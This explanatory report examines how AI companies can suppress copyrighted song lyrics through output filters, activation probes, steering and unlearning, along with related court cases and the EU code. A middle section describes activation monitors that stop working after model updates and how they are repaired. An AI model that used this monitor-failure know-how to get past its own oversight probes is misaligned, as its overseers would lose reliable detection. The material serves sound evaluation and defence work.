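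To change a trained classifier, the company has to retrain it with new labelled examples, and adding one song to tens of thousands may make no difference. The company could include many copies of the song, but the classifier might then learn its vocabulary and start to block other texts about trains and rain. Retraining can change any of the classifier's decisions, so the company has to repeat all its tests and set the threshold again. The publisher can read a revised rule, but for a retrained classifier it can see only test results, preferably for the same cases before and after the change.

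Retraining a probe takes similar work, plus running the examples through the model to record activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary activation detectors need thousands of recorded activations per category to work well and must be retrained for each update. Their rule-based system avoids some of this work, but it has no element for a particular song.

A more basic problem with clamping is that the model may have no feature for the song. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* tested this by asking the open model Gemma-2-9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while steering it with random features at random strengths, in 100 runs. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar found that strong steering reduced recall whichever feature they used, and they found no single feature that was responsible. They concluded that any sufficiently large disturbance interferes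 with memorized text.

The disturbance also impaired other tasks. When the model paraphrased ordinary sentences, its score for similarity of meaning fell from 59 to 50 with steering at a late layer and to 42 with steering at an early one. When asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the steered model gave some unintelligible replies. Other replies kept most of the first sentence and changed only the end, which would not satisfy a publisher. The features were random, so a carefully chosen one might work better. Still, the experiment gives a publisher reason to doubt a company that says it has "switched off" one song but offers no before-and-after test.

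**Unlearning.** All the changes so far leave the song in the model's weights. *Unlearning* is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen the song. In a simple version, the company collects the lyrics and a varied set of texts that the model should still handle well, then adjusts the weights to minimize

L_keep − λ × L_song

Each L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model gives the next word of the song a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. The minus sign in the formula rewards the model for getting the song wrong, and λ sets how strongly. The engineers have to decide when to stop training, because the error on the song has no upper limit and training can keep improving the formula's value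 by making the model ever worse at predicting the song's words, including common ones like "love" and "night".

### Whether a model can forget one work

The only sure way to remove a song's influence is to retrain the model without that song, which is far too expensive to do for one complaint. Unlearning only approximates this, and it can change how the model handles other texts. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* summarizes work by Chang and colleagues, who tried to find the parts of a model that store particular passages. Removing those parts often affected other memorized passages, and some of them were also needed for ordinary language.

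Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion parameters in *MUSE*, a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter books and news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word recall, but they often made the models worse at other tasks. They also worked poorly with large amounts of material and with successive removal requests. Methods may have improved since then, and a song is much shorter than a series of novels, so a request to remove one song should be easier. But publishers complain about hundreds of songs, so the poor results with successive requests matter more here.

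Small losses add up. Suppose each round of unlearning leaves the model with 99.8% of its previous score on some test, a loss that few users would notice. After 50 rounds, it has

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about 90% of the original score, if the losses multiply in this way. A company would probably collect complaints and process them together, but then the publisher has to wait, and a filter has to block the song in the meantime.

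Unlearning is also the hardest change to reverse for a single song. If it turns out that the publisher doesn't own song 12, the company can restore the model from before that round of unlearning, but it then has to repeat the later rounds. The publisher also can't confirm that the song is gone by inspecting the new weights. It has to rely on test results, which show only whether the tested requests still produce the lyrics. To prove that the weights contain no trace of the song, the company would need to compare the model with one that was never trained on the song, and it usually doesn't have one.

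### When the next update breaks the fix

A company can fix a probe after a complaint and later make it fail by updating the model, because the probe's weights were chosen for the old model's activations. This problem is called *monitor staleness*. In the earlier example, w = (3, −1), b = −4, and a violation with the activation (2, 1) scored 0.73. If an update changes the activation for the same text to (1.6, 1.4), the total is 4.8 − 1.4 − 4 = −0.6 and the score drops to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.6, the unchanged probe no longer acts on the text.

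Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes keep working after a model is updated. The study trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. It then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. Duan completed 2,520 tests, each with a different combination of model, probe task, update, layer and training run.

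Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights that a company can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same training on a quantized model.

| Update | Cells | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 840 | 0.83% to 3.33% | 0% |
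| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 cells amount to far fewer than 2,520 independent tests, because many differ only in the layer or the training run, and separate and merged LoRA failed in nearly the same places. The models are also small. These limits hardly weaken the main finding, because the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and consistent across both models. But the exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, whose engineers would pick the best layer instead of averaging over six.

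None of the probes was designed to detect copied text, but the results suggest that a lyrics probe could be among the fragile ones. The personal-data probes did worst, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Duan suggests this may be because they depend on small details of the text, as a lyrics probe might. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read replies lost more than probes that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030), and a lyrics probe would normally read replies. Training a model to handle personal data differently also did the most damage to the personal-data probes, so training a model to stop reciting songs might damage the probe used to detect recited lyrics.

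The damage was usually repairable. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a check of 42 cells, so the information was still there in a different direction. Duan also tried a cheaper repair:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one, and save both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones.
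3. Apply the unchanged probe to the mapped activations.

In the example, A would turn (1.6, 1.4) back into something close to (2, 1). Nobody has to read or label any replies. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A cell counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That definition is generous, but the typical result was much better. For personal data, the best repaired AUROC was between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

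The company needs the old model for step 1, so it should keep that model until the repair. It also has to recheck the threshold.

Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so removing one publisher's song from a model can weaken the probe that protects another publisher's song. It could even weaken a probe for dangerous requests. The company should therefore test all of the model's probes after every round of unlearning.

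Unlike an activation control, an output filter doesn't become outdated when the model changes, because it gives the same reply the same verdict whichever model wrote it. But a new model may write different replies, such as looser versions of the lyrics that a filter's list misses. The order in the Anthropic case covers new models, so the company has to test them whichever kind of control it uses. The simplest way is to turn each complaint into a permanent test. If 300 replies for a song are all clean, that rules out a failure rate above about 1%. Testing the 500 songs in the lawsuit this way would take 150,000 requests per update. Software can do this easily, but people would have to read the borderline replies.

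### Europe's code of practice

The Anthropic order covers only one company and a few publishers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, is broader. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, including its requirement to have a copyright policy. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

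Under Measure 1.4 of the copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For models released under free and open-source licences, it is enough to warn users in the documentation, according to Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act*.

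An earlier draft came closer to requiring changes inside the model. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* reports that the draft called for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model "memorizes copyrighted training content" to the point of repeatedly producing infringing output. COMMUNIA points out that the final text has no such model-level measure. A company can therefore plausibly meet Measure 1.4 with an output filter, without removing the song from the model's weights.

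The filter has to cover downstream systems built on the model, because the measure is aimed at the risk that those systems will produce infringing output. A provider that runs the model on its own servers for other companies can apply a filter or a probe to every reply. If it hands over the weights instead, the customer can leave out the filter or probe, and only changes to the weights themselves come with the model.

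Measure 1.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) requires signatories to provide an electronic contact point and a way for rights holders to complain. Signatories must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the code doesn't set a number of days. Complaints concern breaches of the code's commitments, so the publisher would do better to write that the safeguards failed to stop its song than to write only that the chatbot infringed its copyright. The Anthropic order goes further by requiring a written answer that says when and how the company will act.

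Most of the large developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, so the copyright commitments don't bind it. Meta and xAI still have to meet the AI Act's own copyright duty and show in some other way that they do.

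Signing the Code of Practice doesn't prove compliance with the Act. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models, but only from August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. A publisher that complains about an older model may therefore get an answer from the company's contact point well before any regulator can require one.

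### Removing one output or keeping a song out

The publisher wants its lyrics kept out of future replies, which is closer to staydown than to taking down one copy. A German court imposed an obligation much like staydown on a music generator in 2026.

Suno's software produces finished songs from a short description. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued Suno over songs including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", as reported in n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court prohibited Suno from producing output that closely imitates six German songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. The prohibition covers new imitations even if GEMA hasn't found and reported them.

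Under the Anthropic order, the company may decline to fix a failure the publishers report, but it risks returning to court. Suno cannot decline to act on the six songs, and it has to work out what "closely imitates" means for its software. A fingerprint of the original recording would catch a near-copy of the sound but could miss a new performance with the same tune and words, so a filter might have to compare melodies and lyrics as well. The filter's limits must be strict enough to comply with the ban, but if they are too strict, they will also block songs that merely share a style or a common chord sequence.

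The court also found that the model itself contained copies. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes how the court compared the memorized songs to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of the original. This finding affects the choice of control because an output filter can stop the six songs from reaching users, but filters, probes and steering all leave any copies in the weights. Of the four responses to the publisher's complaint, only unlearning tries to remove the copy, and it has the weakest proof of success.

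### Who speaks for the user

All these procedures start with a rights holder, and none gives users a way to object. The Anthropic order covers output that reproduces lyrics "in whole or in part" and works derived from them. Read literally, that could include a parody or a line quoted in a review. The publishers can go back to court if the guardrails are too weak, but a critic who can't get a quotation isn't a party to the case. The European code limits its safeguards to reproduction "in an infringing manner", which leaves room for lawful quotation, but only rights holders can use its complaint mechanism.

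A company that wants to close the publisher's complaint therefore has a reason to block too much. Suppose that each month 600 users ask for the song's full lyrics and 400 ask for something lawful, such as an explanation of the chorus with one line quoted. After the fix, the control stops 590 of the first group and 60 of the second. The company can truthfully tell the publisher that it now blocks 98% of attempts to get the lyrics. It now also refuses 15% of the lawful requests, and if one in 20 of those 60 users complains, it will hear from three people.

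A company could offer its chatbot's users a process like the counter-notice that uploaders have under section 512. The refusal would name the song and the rule, and the user could press a button to send a saved copy of the blocked reply to a person for review. If the block was wrong, the company would correct the rule within a fixed period and add the reply to its permanent tests, so that a change made after a publisher's next complaint doesn't reintroduce the mistake.

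This works best with a match list. A probe or steering can't identify the song, so the company would have to test lawful requests about it before and after each fix to find any damage. In its written answer to the publisher, the company could report how often the lyrics still get through and how many lawful replies the fix now stops.

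## How the choice affects liability in court

If the company's fix doesn't satisfy the publisher, the publisher can sue. American copyright law offers it three kinds of claim over lyrics in a chatbot's replies, and gives the company one main defence:

- *Direct infringement* means that the company itself copied, distributed or displayed the song without permission.
- *Contributory infringement* means that someone else, such as a user, infringed, and that the company culpably helped or encouraged it.
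- *Vicarious infringement* means that the company profited directly from someone else's infringement that it had the right and ability to stop.
- *Fair use* permits some unauthorized copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

A control that keeps lyrics from users can leave less to sue over. It can also hurt the company in court, because a company that built a lyrics filter evidently knew that its model could print lyrics. Courts have considered both arguments. But no known ruling depends on an activation control, so we can only infer how a court would treat probes or steering from cases about filters, training and unspecified guardrails.

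### Two rulings in which controls helped

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, and a filter helped the company's case. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that the trained models held compressed copies of the books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. But the public version of Claude had additional software that filtered the model's inputs and outputs, which Alsup compared to Google Books' limits on how much of a book any one user can see. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user, and Alsup wrote that they "would have a different case" if it had.

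Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, shows that the absence of infringing output counted in Anthropic's favour under three of the four fair use factors: the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

The ruling is weak evidence that the filter worked. Alsup cites an expert on the authors' side when he describes the filter, and he gives no error rate or test results. Nobody needed them, because the authors had made no claim about outputs. In the music publishers' case against the same company, the plaintiffs collected Claude's replies and say the replies contain the lyrics to all 499 songs.

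The filter also had no bearing on how Anthropic had obtained the books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and Alsup held that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

Two days after the Bartz ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the Llama models. Meta had given Llama further training to make it less likely to recite its training data, so the restraint was in the weights. In experiments, even with prompts designed to make them recite, no model produced more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. Chhabria considered this too little to matter. Meta won mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

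Judge Alsup therefore had a description of a filter and no complaint about outputs that got past it, while Judge Chhabria had measurements of Llama's output. Other researchers could check those measurements because anyone can download Llama. The measurements covered the books of thirteen authors, so they don't show how much Llama reproduces from a more famous book.

Both judges considered how much protected text the system produced, and neither gave any weight to where the control was. A probe or steering that kept lyrics from users should therefore help a company as much as an output filter would. But if the publisher disputes that the control works, the company will need test results that the publisher's expert can check. For an activation control, that means giving the expert access to the running model.

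### When guardrails became evidence of knowledge

Music publishers cited Anthropic's guardrails in their claims against the company. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their contributory and vicarious infringement claims but let them amend their complaint. The amended complaint gave more detail about how the guardrails worked, and the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), issued on October 6, allowed both claims to proceed.

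Under the law at the time, a company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew of someone else's infringement and either materially contributed to it or induced it. For online services, this could mean knowing that specific infringing material was available and failing to take "simple measures" against it. Anthropic argued only that it hadn't known of any specific lyrics reaching users, or of any user who had asked for them. The publishers answered with four allegations about the guardrails:

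1. Anthropic had adopted guardrails before the lawsuit because it had detected specific cases of infringement.
2. It had collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, including copied lyrics, to develop and improve them.
3. Each time a request for lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic learned of that request.
4. It had studied how users tried to avoid the guardrails, and cases in which the guardrails had failed.

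Lee held that these allegations were enough to infer actual knowledge, so she didn't need to consider the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge.

At that stage of a case, a judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that Anthropic knew. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true". But the ruling did give companies a reason to avoid keeping good records of failures, which an auditor would want, because those records could make them easier to sue. Keeping no records would not have been safe either, because courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge.

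On the vicarious claim, Anthropic disputed only whether it had a direct financial interest in the infringement. Lee accepted the publishers' allegation that Anthropic is paid when customers request lyrics and again when Claude generates them. She did not have to decide whether Anthropic could supervise what users did. A company that can block individual replies, with either a filter or a probe, would have trouble denying that it can supervise what users do.

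### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

In March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory copyright infringement much harder to prove. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were sharing pirated music. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. A provider is not liable just for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. Plaintiffs must now prove that the provider intended people to use its service for infringement, by showing that it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

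Lee's ruling on the contributory claim depended on the company's knowledge, so the same allegations would probably fail today without evidence of intent. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, and a guardrail against outputting lyrics suggests that the company did not want people to use the chatbot for copying. A control is therefore now more likely to help a company than hurt it on this claim. A company that advertised its chatbot as a free source of song lyrics would still be at risk.

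Music plaintiffs have retreated from such claims in several cases, according to AI Musicpreneur. On April 20, 2026, about a month after the decision, the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in the first suit (Concord Music Group, *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so they can't bring these claims again. They also dropped the vicarious claim from their second suit, but a contributory claim over the downloading of pirated material remains against two of Anthropic's founders.

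What a company knew can still affect how much it pays. A copyright owner in the United States can usually choose *statutory damages*, which don't require proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was *wilful*, meaning that the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. For 499 songs, the ordinary range is about $374,000 to $15 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement is about $75 million. The second suit concerns 20,517 works, for which the maximum is

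20,517 × $150,000 ≈ $3.08 billion

which is consistent with the publishers' demand for more than $3 billion.

Guardrail records could support either side on this point. A company that logged a leak of one song in January and fixed it within a week can show that it tried to prevent copying. If the log instead shows that the leak continued until December, the publisher has good evidence that the company knew and did too little.

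### The 2026 arguments about who makes the copy

Without the contributory and vicarious claims, the publishers' case over Claude's replies depends on direct infringement. Direct infringement requires *volitional conduct* in American courts, which roughly means that the defendant's own actions, and not only a customer's, caused the copying. A shop whose staff copy a songbook to order is making the copies itself, while one that lets customers use its photocopier usually isn't. The two sides disagree about which shop Claude resembles.

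In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers asked for a ruling without a trial. They argue that Anthropic chose the training data, copied it and built a system that sends lyrics to users. They say that Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs when asked directly, and reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests. They argue that holding only users liable would punish people for copying they never asked for. They also describe Anthropic's guardrails as "after-the-fact".

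In its April 2026 filing, Anthropic argues that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer. It also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the replies in evidence, as PayAuthors reports. Anthropic (2024) made a similar argument in opposing the publishers' request for an early injunction, saying that the publishers themselves had carried out the volitional conduct. The publishers reply, citing several rulings, that a company infringes even when it sends the copy to the copyright owner's investigator.

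The dispute over whether the guardrails predate the lawsuit matters mostly for damages and for whether the publishers still need an injunction, because a control can't undo past copying. The January 2025 order doesn't settle either question.

A guardrail might also affect the argument about volition. The publishers quote earlier rulings that a defendant acts volitionally if it "exercised control" over the copying or selected the material. They could argue that a company with a filter decides whether each reply reaches the user. Steering might strengthen that argument, because it changes the words of the reply as the model writes it. The company could answer that it would be strange to treat a failed attempt to prevent copying as a decision to copy. These arguments are speculative, since no court is known to have ruled on the question.

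Lee heard the motions on October 21, 2026. She appeared open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing on October 30, she was more critical and called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", Law360 reports. She had not yet ruled on the motions.

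The answers to her questions about categories of output affect which control the company needs. If only exact or nearly exact lyrics infringe, a list filter covers most of the risk. If mash-ups and loose imitations infringe too, the company will need a control that responds to more than matching words.

### When the plaintiff has no example

A control that works also leaves the publisher without infringing outputs to use as evidence. In the publishers' second suit, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the claim about Claude's outputs because the complaint "lacks even a single example" of an infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Anthropic also challenged a claim about removing copyright notices from lyrics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately asked the judge to dismiss the direct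 claim against him over the downloading of pirated files.

On November 4, 2026, Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and its CEO, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal presumably covers the claims challenged in the two motions. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's motion did not challenge the claim about pirated downloads, and the company had not asked the judge to dismiss the claim about training either. Anthropic had wanted the claim about outputs dismissed permanently, so the chance to amend is a partial success for the publishers.

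Another music company, BMG, faces a similar argument in its suit over 493 compositions. Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss BMG's claim about outputs from newer Claude models, and the hearing is set for February 24, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

An example of leaked lyrics should be easy to find unless leaks are very rare. If the publishers requested each of the 20,517 works once and never got the lyrics, the failure rate for such requests would be below about 3/20,517, or 0.015%, at 95% confidence. The complaint contains no example, but that doesn't prove the publishers ran such a test. It is also weak evidence about how often lyrics leak to users who phrase their requests differently or ask over several turns.

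If courts require plaintiffs to give an example of the output they are suing over, a company whose control blocks outsiders' tests could get the claim dismissed before it has to hand over any logs for that claim. Activation controls and output filters can both give the company this advantage, because a refusal looks the same from outside. The case against OpenAI shows what happens later, when a court orders the company to produce logs.

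### What each control leaves behind

The control's location could matter more once the publisher gets the records. The table lists the most likely uses of those records in court. All of it is inference, because the known rulings don't compare the controls.

| Control | How the record could help the company | How it could help the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| List filter | Shows that the company blocked a named song | Shows that the company knew the model produced that song |
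| Probe | Shows that the company checked the reply | A high score on a reply that went out suggests that it ignored a warning |
| Steering | Shows that the control was on, if the company logged it | Gives little proof that the control prevented anything |

A list filter gives the clearest evidence that a company knew its model could recite a particular song. If the filter blocked the same lyrics 5,000 times last year, the company can't easily deny knowing. The log of a general lyrics probe doesn't identify individual songs, so it is weaker evidence about any one work and less useful to the company in showing that it dealt with a complaint.

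When a filter blocks a finished reply, the model has already written the lyrics, so the company may have made a copy even though nobody outside it sees the text. Steering may avoid this problem. American law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". A draft that the software deletes within a second might not qualify, but one that the company saves as an audit record probably does. The company would have a good fair-use argument, because a record kept to check a filter doesn't replace the song for anyone. If a probe stops the model after six words, much less of the song is copied in the first place.

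Copying songs into the list raises a similar question. Alsup noted that neither side in Bartz had challenged any copies used for the filtering software, and he did not decide the matter. If the publisher supplies its own lyrics for the list, the company can also get permission to use them for that purpose.

### Whether the safe harbour covers generated text

An AI company could try to claim section 512's safe harbour for a chatbot's replies. No court appears to have decided whether the safe harbour covers them, and the wording of the statute makes coverage unlikely for most replies.

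Section 512 covers several kinds of service, and three of them could be relevant:

- Transmission protects a company that passes on material someone else has chosen, without changing it. A model composes its reply, so this is a poor fit.
- Storage protects a host when the infringement occurs because it stored material at a user's direction. A company could argue that the user asked for the reply and that the chat history stores it for the user. The publisher would answer that the infringement took place when the model produced the lyrics, before the service stored anything.
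- Links are the best fit. If the chatbot only gives the address of a website that has the lyrics, the protection for search tools might apply to that link.

A host also loses protection if it has the right and ability to control the infringing activity and earns money directly from it. Courts have generally required more than the ability to delete files, because every host can do that. A company that trains the model, steers its activations and checks every reply has far more influence over the text than a website has over an upload. But it would have most of that influence without the steering or checking, because it built the model, so adding a filter should make little difference to whether the safe harbour applies.

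After *Cox*, websites need the section 512 safe harbour less for contributory claims. A chatbot company's main risk is now direct infringement, and it can't count on section 512 to cover text its own model generated. It should still answer the publisher's notice quickly, because ignoring the notice would make later copying look wilful.

### Copies inside the model

If a model's weights count as an unlawful copy of a song, a company could be liable even if no user sees the lyrics. Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about this within a week of each other in November 2025.

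In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German royalty collector GEMA sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics to nine German songs, including "Atemlos", in response to simple requests. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German law. The court inferred the copy from the output, because such a long match with the original text could hardly be a coincidence. It held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers copies that a company makes to analyse works, but not lasting copies in the finished model.

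OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court rejected both arguments and held OpenAI responsible for the replies as well as for the copies in the models. The judgment was open to appeal. The same court took a similar view of music in its 2026 ruling against Suno.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. On November 4, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

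The two results are less contradictory than they look, since they rest on different facts. The Munich court had lyrics that came out almost word for word, while the model in London did not store the photographs on the judge's findings. The laws also differ, and a third approach comes from Bartz:

| Case | Does the model contain copies? | Result on that point |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | Yes, of the lyrics at issue | Infringement |
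| *Getty v. Stability AI*, London | No | No infringement |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California | The judge assumed so | Fair use, with no infringing outputs alleged |

If the Munich view prevails, using filters, probes or steering to suppress output reduces the number of infringing replies but doesn't remove the copy from the weights. A company could argue that a permanently steered model can no longer recite the song, and so its weights no longer hold a usable copy. But the unsteered weights still exist on the company's servers, and anyone with access to them can switch steering off. The company's other options are unlearning, retraining or buying a licence.

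Under the California approach, a control could matter much more. Alsup treated copies in the model as part of a lawful use, but in that case nothing infringing reached the public. If the control failed often enough, the company might lose the lawful-use argument for the training as well as for the replies. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue that Bartz and Kadrey don't protect Anthropic because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output.

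Suppressing output can also make a copy in the weights harder to prove. GEMA's evidence came from ordinary requests to ChatGPT. If a control had blocked the lyrics, the models would still have contained them, but GEMA would have needed another way to prove it, such as an expert with access to the weights, and might never have succeeded.

A control can also end part of a case. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The block had already given Getty the relief it could have expected from the court on that claim. In 2024, Anthropic made a related argument that the publishers' request for an injunction on outputs was moot.

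### Microsoft's promise to pay

Many companies rent a model and build their own product on it. If the publisher sues such a company over lyrics in its chatbot's output, a contract may decide who pays. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Microsoft introduced one for business users of its Copilot products in 2023 and soon extended it to customers who build products on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

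The promise has conditions. Under the terms that Microsoft published for Azure OpenAI, a customer whose product generates text or code had to:

- include an instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright;
- test the product for copied material, deal with significant problems, and keep a report to show Microsoft if anyone sued;
- set the protected-material filter for text to block matches;
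- set the filter for code either to block matches or to mark them, and in the latter case comply with the licence of the matching code;
- switch on the filter against attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

Output filters suit a contract with these conditions because a customer can document that it used them. It can save its settings, and the data returned with each reply shows whether the protected-material check ran and what it found. If the publisher complains about a reply from March 3, the customer can look up that reply and show Microsoft that the filter was on.

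The same customer could hardly prove that an internal control worked. It doesn't run the model, so it can't see the activations, a probe's score or whether steering was active. It would have to get the evidence from Microsoft, the company that would have to pay. A contract could solve this by making the provider responsible for running the control and keeping the records. The customer would then have to prove only what it did itself.

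The filter condition concerns the settings, so a customer with the filter on still meets it if the filter misses the song, which is when the customer most needs the indemnity. If the filter was switched on but unavailable when the chatbot printed the lyrics, the customer and Microsoft could disagree about whether the required filter was in place. A careful customer would therefore hold back any reply that arrives with the filter's error message, which keeps the lyrics from the user and avoids this dispute.

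The indemnity doesn't change who infringed. The publisher can still sue the customer, Microsoft or both, and a court would decide those claims under copyright law. A customer that loses the indemnity by switching off a filter may not have infringed anything, but it has to pay for its own defence.
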